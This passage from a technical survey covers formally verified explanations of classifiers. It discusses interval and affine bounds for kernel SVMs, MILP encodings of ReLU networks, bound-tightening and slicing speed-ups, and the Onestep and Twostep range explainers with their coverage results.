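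The interval is so wide because the method treats each appearance of a feature as a separate variable. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. In a kernel SVM, every feature appears once for each support vector, so this error can accumulate.

Affine forms reduce the error by keeping track of where each value comes from. They write f1 as 5 + e1 and f2 as 1 + e2, where e1 and e2 lie between −1 and 1 and mean the same thing wherever they appear. Matching terms can then cancel. Squares and exponentials are not affine, so the method replaces each with an affine approximation and adds the error to a single extra term, er. For the same box, the score becomes

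1.635 − 0.681·e1 + 0.001·e2 + 0.753·er

This lies between 0.20 and 3.07, so the class is + throughout the box. Neither method always gives the tighter bounds, so Ranzato and Zanella's tool SAVer runs both and combines their results. It also rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors cannot turn a failed proof into a successful one.

These bounds can fail to prove that a rule is sufficient even when it is. If an explainer treats a failed proof like a solver test that timed out, the finished rule is still correct, but it may contain unnecessary features, and its ranges may be too narrow.

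The parabola example shows how minimality is lost. Let both features have the domain [−1, 1] and take the instance (0.5, 0). With f2 fixed at 0, the score is 2·f1² + 1, which is always positive, so f2 alone is a sufficient explanation. But the bounds have to work with the kernel sum, which at f2 = 0 is

(1 − f1)² + (1 + f1)² − 1

When f1 is free, interval arithmetic puts each square between 0 and 4 and the score between −1 and 7. The deletion algorithm would then keep f1, and the explanation would have two features instead of one. With affine forms, the two squares become 1.5 − 2·e1 and 1.5 + 2·e1, each with an error of at most 0.5. The terms in e1 cancel, which leaves the exact range for the score, 1 to 3, so the algorithm can free f1.

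Affine forms are less exact when we widen f2. With f1 free, the true lower limit for f2 is about −0.146. If we test the whole range up to 1 at once, we can prove the rule with affine bounds only down to about −0.064. Testing the values below and above 0 separately lets us prove it down to about −0.145. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so splitting a box can make a failed proof succeed, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of features.

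Splitting can also prove that a rule is wrong. When the bounds are inconclusive, Pal and colleagues test the corner where the bounds suggest a counterexample is most likely. If that corner is not a counterexample, they cut the box in half along the most influential feature and repeat the search on both halves, up to a time limit. In the parabola example with four corners in class +, they find a counterexample after two cuts. An explainer that used this search could prove many of its features necessary, leaving in doubt only those with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

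Computing the bounds for a 784-pixel MNIST image took a few milliseconds with interval arithmetic and at most half a second with affine forms. The time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors. In one test, each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. SAVer proved that the class stayed the same under any such change for all the digits tested with an RBF kernel and for 96.7% with a polynomial kernel of degree 9.

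Range rules are a harder test because a free feature can take any value in its domain. Ranzato and Zanella ran one such experiment, in which the pixels in a frame around the image were free and the rest were fixed. Proofs succeeded much less often for pictures of clothing than for digits, whose borders contain little information.

With more than two classes, the analysis of even a linear SVM can be inexact. The usual approach trains a separate classifier for each pair of classes and picks the class with the most votes. Ranzato and Zanella describe a five-class problem in which two inputs are both assigned to class 1, with three votes each. Class 5 gets two votes on each input, but from different pairs. A method that checks each pair separately has to allow for class 5 winning all four votes on the same input, so it cannot prove that class 1 always wins. Rocha Filho and colleagues avoided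 the problem in their SVM experiments by reducing every dataset to two classes.

No published method appears to compute range explanations for kernel SVMs. Onestep and Twostep have been applied only to linear SVMs and neural networks, and the reject-option study mentions non-linear SVMs only as future work. Urban and Miné (2021) found in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that most verification methods were for neural networks. But the components for kernel SVMs already exist. The deletion algorithm could use affine bounds to choose the features, and a stepwise or binary search could use the same bounds to widen the ranges. The resulting rules would be correct, but they might include unnecessary features, and their ranges might not be maximal.

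## Neural networks

For each neuron, an exact encoding of a ReLU network has to include both possible formulas and a binary variable that selects one of them.

### Encoding a neuron

Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding that Fischetti and Jo had published in 2018, and Rocha Filho and colleagues use the same one for Onestep. It splits the neuron's sum y into a positive part p and a negative part q, and adds a binary switch z:

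- y = p − q, with p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0
- z is 0 or 1
- if z = 1, then p ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then q ≤ 0

The neuron's output is p. If the sum is 0.7, the only solution is p = 0.7 and q = 0, with the neuron on (z = 0). If the sum is −0.8, the only solution is p = 0 and q = 0.8, with the neuron off (z = 1). Without the switch z, p = 5.7 and q = 5 would also give a sum of 0.7, and the neuron could output 5.7 where a ReLU outputs 0.7.

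MILP solvers accept such "if" conditions directly, as indicator constraints. The main alternative is the big-M encoding, which replaces them with ordinary inequalities but needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the sum. It has no q, and its switch a is 1 when the neuron is on:

- p ≥ 0 and p ≥ y
- p ≤ U·a
- p ≤ y − L·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes p ≤ y, so p equals y. If a = 0, the third becomes p ≤ 0, so p equals 0. In each case, the other upper limit on p has no effect, provided that y lies between L and U.

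Very large bounds can cause rounding problems. If U is 100,000 and the solver accepts 0.00001 as 0, a neuron that should be off can output 1. Such errors add false counterexamples but do not remove real ones, so they can make a rule longer or narrower than necessary, but they cannot make it insufficient.

To encode a whole network, we use the outputs p of one layer as the inputs to the next. The last layer has no ReLUs, so it needs no switches.

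### When another class wins

The remaining constraint says that some other class scores at least as high as the instance's class. Let o_c be the output for the instance's class and o_j the output for another class j. The condition is that o_c ≤ o_j for at least one j. This is an "or" condition, so the encoding needs another binary variable, r_j, for each other class:

- if r_j = 1, then o_c ≤ o_j
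- the sum of all the r_j is at least 1

The second line makes the solver choose at least one winning class. Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha give a big-M version of the first line in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (2025):

o_c − o_j ≤ (U_c − L_j)·(1 − r_j)

Here U_c is an upper bound on o_c, and L_j is a lower bound on o_j. Suppose U_c = 5 and L_j = −1. With r_j = 0, the constraint requires only that o_c − o_j be at most 6, which always holds given these bounds. With r_j = 1, it requires that o_c be at most o_j.

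A network with N hidden neurons and k classes therefore needs up to N + k − 1 binary variables. The largest network for which Rocha Filho and colleagues computed ranges has 34 hidden neurons and two classes, so it needs up to 35.

These constraints, together with the domains and the conditions of the rule, describe all the counterexamples. The deletion algorithm uses them unchanged, and Onestep adds the objective of minimising or maximising one of the network's inputs.

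### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with two features, x1 and x2, each with the domain [0, 1], and the score

2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.3

The class is + if the score is at least 0. We can treat this as a network with two outputs, the score and a constant 0. For the instance (0.9, 0.2), the neurons' sums are 0.7 and 0.1, so the score is 1.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.2 and the class is +.

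The constraints for a counterexample are

- x1 − x2 = p1 − q1
- x1 + x2 − 1 = p2 − q2
- 2·p1 + p2 − 0.3 ≤ 0

plus the conditions on the two switches. The deletion algorithm first tries to free x1 with x2 fixed at 0.2. At x1 = 0, both neurons are off and the score is −0.3, so it keeps x1. It then tries to free x2 with x1 fixed at 0.9. The two switches allow four on/off patterns, and within each the score is linear. The table shows the lowest score for each pattern in this test. Its last column is for Onestep, which looks for the highest x1 up to 0.9 at which a counterexample exists when x2 is free.

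| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Lowest score when x1 = 0.9 | Highest x1 with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| on | off | 1.3 | 0.575 |
| off | on | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| off | off | impossible | 0.5 |

The lowest score with x1 = 0.9 is 0.5, at x2 = 0.9, so the algorithm can free x2. The explanation is {x1}.

Onestep's solution for the lower end is 0.65, the highest value in the last column. At (0.65, 0.65), the first neuron outputs 0, the second outputs 0.3 and the score is 0. An input with a score of 0 still belongs to class +, so the exact range for x1 is [0.65, 1]. The solver's constraint counts a score of 0 as a counterexample, so with a safety margin of 0.001 Onestep would start the range at 0.651. Searching upward from 0.9, it finds no counterexample, so the range extends to 1.

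As with a polynomial kernel, testing only the corners of the rule's box would not be enough. With the rule "x1 is at least 0.6", all four corners belong to class + and their lowest score is 0.3, but the point (0.6, 0.6), also in the box, scores −0.1.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation, also called the box method, tests a rule with less computation. It carries the features' ranges through the network layer by layer, using the same interval arithmetic as for kernel SVMs. At a ReLU, it replaces any negative endpoint with 0.

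With x1 fixed at 0.9 and x2 free, the method gives these results:

| Quantity | Interval from the box method |
|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| output of each neuron | 0 to 0.9 |
| score | −0.3 to 2.4 |

The true range of the score is 0.5 to 1.5. The box method cannot prove that the class stays +, because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x2 and so allows both to output 0 at once. This cannot happen, since the first outputs 0 only if x2 is at least 0.9 and the second only if x2 is at most 0.1.

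An explainer that used only this method would therefore keep x2. Its rule with fixed values would be "x1 is 0.9 and x2 is 0.2", which is correct but not minimal. The unnecessary feature also reduces coverage. If the explainer widened x1 first and then x2, again using only box bounds, it would get "x1 is at least 0.35 and x2 is at most 0.2". This rule covers 13% of the domain, compared with 35% for "x1 is at least 0.65".

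### What makes the solver slow

A neuron is stable if its sum cannot change sign within the ranges being tested. If L is at least 0, the neuron is always on and p = y. If U is at most 0, it is always off and p = 0. Only unstable neurons therefore need binary variables.

The solver's work also depends on how much it can rule out before choosing any switch settings. It first solves the LP relaxation, an LP in which each switch can take any value from 0 to 1. In the big-M encoding, the relaxation allows a neuron's output to be anything from max(0, y) up to

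U·(y − L)/(U − L)

For example, if L = −1 and U = 1, a neuron with a sum of 0 can output up to 0.5 in the relaxation. Tighter bounds lower this limit.

The relaxation never allows an output below the true one. It is therefore exact for the instance (0.9, 0.2), because both neurons can only raise the score and a counterexample must have a low score. Instances of class − are harder. For example, (0.2, 0.6) has both neurons off and a score of −0.3, and its explanation must include both features. To find the upper end of the range for x1, Onestep fixes x2 at 0.6 and searches for the smallest x1 above 0.2 at which the score reaches 0.

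If L and U come from the whole domain, they are −1 and 1 for both neurons, and the relaxation already allows a score of 0.7 at the instance itself. It therefore says nothing about where the range should end. With x2 fixed at 0.6 and x1 between 0.2 and 1, the bounds narrow to −0.4 and 0.4 for the first neuron and −0.2 and 0.6 for the second. The solver can then proceed as follows:

| Switches chosen so far | Smallest x1 allowed by the LP |
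|---|---|
| none | 0.371 |
| neuron 2 off | no solution |
| neuron 2 on | 0.45 |
| neuron 2 on, neuron 1 off | no solution |
| both on | 0.633 |

This process is called branching. The solver needed five LPs to prove that the class first changes at 0.633. If it had stopped after the first, Onestep could safely have ended the range just short of 0.371, but would have lost about 60% of the possible widening.

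With a safety margin of 0.001, the range for x1 is 0 to about 0.632, and Onestep then widens the range for x2 to about 0.598 to 0.667. This range reaches neither end of x2's domain, because lowering x2 raises the first neuron's sum and raising x2 raises the second's.

In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) measured the effects of unstable neurons and loose relaxations separately. Tsay trained networks with two inputs and layers of 25 neurons to approximate mathematical test functions, then used a MILP solver to search for the input with the lowest output. For one function, the solver took an average of 4 seconds on ordinarily trained networks with two hidden layers and 244 seconds on those with three. With five, it reached its 30-minute limit.

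Tsay also trained networks with a penalty on loose relaxations, on wide bounds, or on both. These are the averages for five hidden layers, with the mildest penalties:

| Training penalty | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Cases examined | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 125.0 | 350.81 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 |
| loose relaxation | 125.0 | 0.01 | 693,029 | 582.14 |
| wide bounds | 79.2 | 0.24 | 1,280 | 1.73 |
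| both | 77.2 | 0.00 | 204 | 0.60 |

A tight relaxation alone still left the solver with hundreds of thousands of cases, because every neuron remained unstable. Stabilising about a third of the neurons helped far more. None of the penalties at this strength increased the five-layer networks' average prediction error across the three functions tested.

These networks predicted numbers instead of classes, and every input was free to vary. An explanation fixes some features, which can stabilise neurons without any special training. Training penalties also produce a different network, so they help only someone who has not yet settled on a classifier.

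For an existing network, one can compute better bounds. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that bounds from interval propagation typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. They tightened them by solving two LPs for each neuron, one to minimise its sum and one to maximise it. Across 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, this cut the distance between L and U to about 54% of its original size, but raised the share of stable neurons by only 5.5% on average. Among problems solved with both the original and the tighter bounds, solving the final problem took about 57% as long with the tighter ones. Few additional problems finished within the five-minute limit.

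Solving a MILP for each neuron gives even tighter bounds. Plate and colleagues rejected this because it takes more time than it saves later. The tradeoff is different for an explainer, which can compute bounds for the whole domain once and reuse them in every test for every instance.

### Fewer variables

Carvalho and colleagues asked whether the big-M encoding makes explanations faster to compute than the encoding with indicator constraints. They counted the variables and constraints in each encoding for a network with n features, N hidden neurons and k classes. The numbers in brackets are for 16 features, 40 hidden neurons and two classes.

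| | Indicator constraints | Big-M |
|---|---|---|
| Real variables | n + k + 2N (98) | n + k + N (58) |
| Binary variables | N + k − 1 (41) | N + k − 1 (41) |
| Constraints | n + 2k + 5N (220) | n + 2k + 4N (180) |

The big-M encoding uses one fewer real variable and one fewer constraint per neuron because it leaves out the negative part q. Both encodings have the same number of binary variables.

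The main experiment used 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features and networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The team explained every instance with both encodings, using fixed values and the deletion algorithm. They also measured how long each encoding took to build, including the MILPs that find bounds for the neurons.

The big-M encoding was faster to build than the one with indicator constraints on 11 of the 12 datasets, by up to 18%. Computing explanations took about the same time with either encoding. Indicator constraints had the lower average time on seven datasets, but the differences were small compared with the variation between instances. The similarity surprised Carvalho and colleagues. A likely reason is that both encodings have the same number of binary variables, which the solver branches on.

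They also report a saving of up to 16% in total time. This figure is for a heart disease dataset and matches the drop in the time needed to build the encoding once and explain one instance, from 4.17 seconds with indicator constraints to 3.47 with big-M. For 100 instances, the same averages give totals of 44.8 and 44.1 seconds, a saving of less than 2%.

Results were less uniform in additional tests on the voting dataset. With a single hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, computing explanations was about 8% to 41% faster with the big-M encoding. With two hidden layers of 10 to 40 neurons each, neither encoding had a clear advantage.

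The study also left whole-number features unscaled to avoid treating them as continuous. A MILP can constrain such features to whole numbers, which rules out counterexamples such as a patient with 2.5 pregnancies.

### Removing switches with box bounds

Although interval propagation cannot replace the solver, it can reduce the solver's work. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, add it to the deletion algorithm. For each feature, their method takes these steps:

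1. Compute box bounds for every neuron, with the feature free and the other features as they are in the current test.
2. If the lowest possible output for the instance's class is above the highest possible output for every other class, free the feature without calling the solver.
3. Otherwise, compare the box bounds with exact bounds for the whole domain, computed once after training, and keep the tighter bound at each end.
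4. Remove the switch of every neuron that these bounds show to be stable, and give the simplified MILP to the solver.
5. Restore the original bounds before testing the next feature.

The box bounds can be tighter than the exact ones because they use the feature values fixed in the current test. In the two-neuron network, the exact bounds on x1 + x2 − 1 over the whole domain are −1 and 1. With x2 fixed at 0.2 and x1 free, the box bounds are −0.8 and 0.2.

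An inconclusive box test is always followed by an exact one, so the final explanation is still subset-minimal. It is the same explanation the original algorithm would find.

Gomes and colleagues tested the method on 14 networks with 3 to 8 layers and 3 to 16 neurons per layer. They explained 15 to 180 instances for each network. For seven of the networks, the table gives the average time per explanation, calculated from the reported totals.

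| Dataset | Features | Layers × neurons | Seconds, original | Seconds, with box bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 × 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sonar | 60 | 6 × 8 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 × 12 | 7.66 | 2.79 |
| Digits | 64 | 3 × 8 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Digits | 64 | 6 × 12 | 19.47 | 2.09 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 × 8 | 72.78 | 122.19 |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 × 8 | 458.53 | 125.66 |

The largest reduction was about 89%, for the digits network with six layers of 12 neurons. But the new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones. Computing the bounds and rewriting the constraints takes time for every feature, so the method saves time overall only if the original MILPs are hard.

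The simplification removed between 32% and 68% of the binary variables, while the bounds for the whole domain alone removed at most 23%. Gomes and colleagues report that total solver time for the larger MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. That figure is hard to interpret because the reported solver time with the new method on the other four datasets is always about 0.003 seconds per instance, whether there are 4 features or 64. This suggests that the timer did not capture all the solver calls. The total times in the table do not depend on this measurement.

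The box method is the simplest way to propagate bounds. Gomes and colleagues suggest trying more precise methods that track how neurons depend on one another, as affine forms do for kernel SVMs. These would settle more tests without the solver, but each test would take longer.

### Slicing the domain

Dividing the domain also gives tighter bounds, as it does for kernel SVMs. In the two-neuron network, the box method could not prove that x2 is unnecessary when x1 is 0.9. If we cut the domain of x2 in half, it can:

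| Range of x2 | First neuron's sum | Second neuron's sum | Lowest score from the box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.1 |

In each half, one of the neurons is always on, so the method no longer allows both to output 0.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, use such cuts to simplify the MILPs in the deletion algorithm. They prove that a set of fixed features is sufficient for the whole domain exactly when it is sufficient for both halves, because any counterexample lies in one half or the other (or on the cut, which belongs to both). If the solver finds a counterexample in the first half, it can skip the second.

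Slicing the domains of s features gives 2ˢ parts, so the team sliced at most three features, chosen at random. They used five datasets with 9 to 25 features and networks with two, three or four hidden layers of 16 neurons. The table shows the total time in seconds to explain a fixed set of instances with the four-layer networks, and the share of binary variables removed when three features were sliced.

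| Dataset | No slicing | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | Binary variables removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 387 | 455 | 466 | 460 | 0% |
| Hepatitis | 463 | 434 | 510 | 626 | 1.5% |
| Australian | 6,156 | 6,017 | 5,196 | 3,867 | 23.4% |
| Heart | 3,318 | 2,458 | 2,524 | 1,974 | 4.8% |
| Glass | 218 | 254 | 233 | 171 | 2.0% |

Slicing three features reduced the time by 40% on the heart data and 37% on the Australian credit data, but increased it by 35% on the hepatitis data. The results were also mixed with three hidden layers. With two hidden layers, slicing increased the time on every dataset.

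Depth affects whether slicing saves time, because the unsliced problems become much harder as hidden layers are added. On the heart data, explaining the instances without slicing took 10 seconds with two hidden layers, 70 with three and 3,318 with four. When an unsliced problem takes a fraction of a second, solving up to eight smaller ones instead is likely to take longer.

Queiroz and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the removal of binary variables. The heart data fit this explanation poorly, since the bounds for the whole domain had already removed 3% of these variables and slicing raised the share only to 4.8%. Tighter bounds on the remaining neurons may have helped more. The gains may also be partly due to chance, because the study used one network for each dataset and depth, and a different random choice of features could have given different times. Choosing the features that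 stabilise the most neurons would be a natural next step.

### Applying the speed-ups to ranges

All three studies computed explanations with fixed values only. In the work on MILP encodings described here, only Rocha Filho and colleagues produced ranges. On their single-hidden-layer networks, Onestep took at most about two seconds per rule on average.

Any of the three methods can still speed up a range explainer's first stage, the choice of features, without modification.

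Each method could also be used in the second stage, which widens the ranges. The big-M encoding needs no change, since Onestep only adds an objective. Box bounds could replace some of Onestep's solver calls. For the instance (0.2, 0.6), the bounds show that both neurons are off when x2 is fixed at 0.6 and x1 is anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the range for x1 can extend down to 0 without a solver.

Simplification may help less as the ranges grow, because wider ranges give looser bounds. In this example, the first neuron's sum can vary by 0.8 when Onestep looks for the upper end of x1, and by about 1.03 when it then looks for the upper end of x2, by which point x1 already has a range. In a rule with many features, the features widened last would gain the least from simplification.

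With slicing, Onestep would have to solve an optimisation problem for each part of the domain and use the solution closest to the instance. For the instance (0.9, 0.2), the highest x1 with a counterexample is 0.6 when x2 is at most 0.5, and 0.65 when x2 is at least 0.5, so the range must stop at 0.65. After finding 0.6 in the first part, the solver could save some work by searching the second part only for values of x1 above 0.6. Unlike the deletion algorithm, however, Onestep could not stop after finding a counterexample in one part, because another part might contain a closer one.

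## Choosing among many maximal ranges

A maximal rule may not be the largest, because narrowing one range may allow a larger gain in another. In the running example, the score is 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1 and the instance is (0.9, 0.8, 0.2). If we ignore the safety margin ε, Onestep widens the explanation {f1, f2} to "f1 is at least 0.6 and f2 is at least 0.8" if it starts with f1, or to "f1 is at least 0.9 and f2 is at least 0.2" if it starts with f2. Each rule covers 8% of the domain.

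To find the largest rule for these two features, let the lower ends be a for f1 and b for f2. The worst case has f3 at 1, where the lowest score is 2a + b − 2, so the rule is sufficient exactly when 2a + b is at least 2. A maximal rule uses up the slack, so b = 2 − 2a. The area is then

(1 − a)·(1 − b) = (1 − a)·(2a − 1)

Its derivative is 3 − 4a, which is 0 at a = 0.75. The largest rule is therefore "f1 is at least 0.75 and f2 is at least 0.5", and it covers 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the domain.

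The same answer follows from the widths of the ranges, s1 and s2. The rule is sufficient when 2·s1 + s2 is at most 1. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the box is largest when 2·s1 and s2 are both 0.5. In any linear SVM, the largest box for a given set of features has the same weight times width for every feature, unless that would extend a range beyond its domain or exclude the instance.

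The largest box overall may use more features than necessary. With all three features in the rule, the condition becomes 2·s1 + s2 + s3 ≤ 2. The largest box then has f1 at least 0.667, f2 at least 0.333 and f3 at most 0.667. It covers 14.8% of the domain, more than any two-feature rule, although f1 and f2 alone are sufficient when fixed at the instance's values. Readers who want the shortest rule may therefore need a different explanation from those who want the broadest.

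### Twostep

Rocha Filho and colleagues designed Twostep to divide the slack among more features. It has a parameter p between 0 and 1 and goes through the features twice:

1. On the first pass, it finds each range as Onestep does but widens it only partly. If Onestep would give the range [l, u] to a feature with the value v, Twostep keeps [v − p·(v − l), v + p·(u − v)] and moves on to the next feature.
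2. On the second pass, it extends each range as far as the current ranges of the other features allow.

With p = 1, the result is the same as Onestep's. In the running example, p = 0.5 gives these lower ends:

| Pass | Feature | Lowest safe value | Lower end kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 1 | f2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | f1 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 2 | f2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both upper ends reach 1 on the second pass. The final rule, f1 ≥ 0.675 and f2 ≥ 0.65, covers 0.325 × 0.35 = 11.4% of the domain.

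The rule is sufficient and maximal up to ε for the same reasons as Onestep's, since the ranges only grow on the second pass.

For a linear SVM, Twostep's first pass gives each feature a fraction p of the slack left by the earlier features, and its second pass gives the first feature all the slack that remains. With two features, the second one ends up with p·(1 − p) of the slack, which is at most a quarter. The largest box in the running example gives each feature half, so no value of p produces it.

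In longer rules, a smaller p spreads the slack more evenly. The tenth feature gets about 0.1% of the slack with p = 0.5 and about 1.9% with p = 0.25.

### Width, volume and instances covered

Rocha Filho and colleagues measure a rule in two ways. One is the average width of its ranges, and the other is its coverage, the number of inputs that satisfy it. A third possible measure is volume, the product of the widths after rescaling every domain to run from 0 to 1. For the rules above, width and volume disagree:

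| Rule | Width of f1 | Width of f2 | Average width | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onestep, f1 first | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.080 |
| Onestep, f2 first | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.450 | 0.080 |
| Twostep, f1 first, p = 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.338 | 0.114 |
| Largest two-feature box | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The rule with the highest average width is one of the two smallest by volume. One very wide range can raise the average even if it leaves another range very narrow.

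Two published rules for a flower in the Iris data show the same effect. The flower has a sepal length of 4.6, a sepal width of 3.4, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.3, and a linear SVM classifies it as setosa. Neither rule restricts the sepal length.

| Feature | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| Petal length | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
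| Petal width | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Flowers covered, out of 150 | 8 | 13 |

Onestep used all the slack to widen the sepal width range, so the upper ends for petal length and petal width stayed at the flower's own values. Twostep narrowed the sepal width range and widened the other two. On the rescaled features, the average width fell from about 0.31 to 0.30, while the volume roughly doubled, from 0.44% to 0.94% of the domain.

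Twostep does not always increase the volume. For the diabetes patient whose rule opened the first section, it raises the lower end of the glucose range from 188.96 to 190.56 and reduces the lower end of the BMI range from 35.66 to 34.45. The glucose range loses 16% of its width and the BMI range gains only 4%, so the volume falls by about 13%. The BMI range was already wide because it extended to 67.10, and Twostep does not adjust for this when it divides the slack.

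Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that a rule's volume is zero if even one feature is fixed at a single value. For example, one of Onestep's rules for the wine data fixes flavanoids at 0.34. Twostep widened that range to 0.34 to 0.48. Kolárik and colleagues suggest counting the fixed features first, then comparing volumes over the remaining ones. They also suggest checking whether one rule contains another. This needs no measure of size but often gives no answer, because many rules overlap without either containing the other.

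Volume also gives impossible inputs the same weight as common ones. Counting the dataset instances that each rule covers avoids this, but in a small dataset most rules may cover only the instance they explain.

### Coverage on twelve datasets

Rocha Filho and colleagues trained a linear SVM and a neural network on 25% of each of twelve datasets and explained every instance in the remaining 75%. The table shows the average number of instances in the dataset that a rule covered, with p = 0.25 for Twostep. The minimum is 1 because every rule covers the instance it explains.

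| Dataset | Features | Instances | SVM, Onestep | SVM, Twostep | Network, Onestep | Network, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 150 | 30.41 | 35.04 | 19.57 | 21.81 |
| Blood transfusion | 4 | 748 | 519.92 | 520.85 | 149.55 | 157.78 |
| Banknote | 4 | 1,372 | 36.03 | 49.60 | 25.15 | 33.34 |
| User knowledge (UKMO) | 5 | 403 | 38.29 | 37.81 | 12.85 | 13.91 |
| Vertebral column | 6 | 310 | 27.51 | 27.89 | 12.94 | 14.34 |
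| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 12.07 | 15.52 | 7.42 | 8.90 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 24.66 | 26.19 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Climate model crashes | 18 | 540 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Parkinson's | 22 | 195 | 2.20 | 2.21 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Twostep increased coverage by up to 72.60%, the study's headline result. This gain was for the network on the glass data, where average coverage rose from 1.46 to 2.52 instances, or about one more instance out of 214. The largest gain for an SVM was 42%, on the banknote data with p = 0.5. Coverage there rose from 36.03 to 51.00 instances, which is still less than 4% of the dataset.

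With 13 or more features, most rules covered only their own instance, whichever method produced them. Rocha Filho and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. It is hard to avoid with long rules, because an input has to meet every condition. A rule with ten ranges would cover about one instance in 1,024 if each range contained half of the instances and the features were independent.

Results differed greatly between instances, which the averages do not show. On the banknote data, Twostep's rules for the SVM covered anywhere from 66% fewer to 5,000% more instances than Onestep's. A gain of 5,000% could mean a rise from 1 instance to 51. For the SVM on the UKMO data, Twostep covered fewer instances in 89 cases, more in 60 and the same number in 154. Its average was slightly lower with every value of p. For the network on the glass data, Twostep covered more instances in 66 cases and fewer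 in 2.

No value of p was best on every dataset. On the glass data, the network's gain fell from 73% with p = 0.25 to 20% with p = 0.75, but on the Iris and banknote data p = 0.5 was best for both classifiers. Since Twostep can also do worse than Onestep, an explainer could run both with several values of p and keep the rule that covers the most. The only drawback would be the extra running time, since all the candidate rules would be correct.

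The reported widths do not fit the study's formula, which averages the widths of the ranges in a rule. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, so the result cannot exceed 1, but the reported averages lie between 2.09 and 17.54. None exceeds the number of features in its dataset, so they may be sums over all the features, with each unrestricted feature counted as 1. However the widths were calculated, they were a poor guide to coverage. For the network on the UKMO data with p = 0.5, the reported width fell by 1.2% while coverage rose by 12.5%.

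### Artificial inputs near the instance

Because real instances are sparse in datasets with many features, Rocha Filho and colleagues also tested the rules on artificial inputs. For each instance, they generated 100 inputs by changing every feature by a random amount of up to d. They used d = 0.1 for most datasets and d = 0.001 for the breast cancer and ionosphere data. They compared Onestep with Twostep at p = 0.25.

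On every dataset and for both classifiers, the cases where Twostep covered more of these artificial inputs than Onestep outnumbered the cases where it covered fewer. For the network on the breast cancer data, Twostep covered more in 136 cases, compared with 2 when coverage was measured on real instances. On the ionosphere data, the number rose from 0 with real instances to 22 with artificial inputs. Some individual gains reached 10,000%, meaning Onestep's rule covered almost none of the artificial inputs and Twostep's covered almost all of them.

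Such gains are possible even when both rules are tiny. In Onestep's rule for a linear SVM with k features, k − 1 of the ranges typically end at the instance's value in the harmful direction. A random change passes each of those ends about half the time, so the rule covers about one nearby input in 2ᵏ⁻¹, however small the changes are. With 11 features, that is one in 1,024. Twostep leaves room beyond the instance's value in each range, as long as the room is larger than ε. If d is smaller than this room, the rule covers every artificial input.

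The test therefore mainly measures whether the instance lies on the edge of its rule. This matters because a patient whose measurements differ very slightly from the instance's should usually satisfy the same rule. But a change of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too small to show much about whether the rule applies to other patients.

### The largest box for tree models

Rocha Filho and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating the choice of ranges as a single optimisation problem. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) had already done this for random forests and boosted trees. Its method searches for the sufficient box with the greatest volume and does not depend on the order of the features.

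The search for the largest box uses two solvers in a loop, much like the search for a smallest explanation. One solver proposes the largest box that contains the instance and excludes every counterexample found so far. The other searches that box for a new counterexample. If it finds one, the first solver must exclude it by narrowing at least one range. The loop ends when a proposed box contains no counterexample. No sufficient box is larger, because every sufficient box excludes all the counterexamples, so the first solver would have proposed the larger one instead.

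Izza and colleagues illustrate this with the small Iris forest described earlier and the setosa flower with a petal width of 0.2. The first proposal is the whole domain. Suppose the second solver returns the versicolor counterexample, which differs only in its petal width of 0.8. The petal-width range must then end at 0.75. The next proposal restricts only petal width and has no counterexamples, so it becomes the rule, which covers a quarter of the domain.

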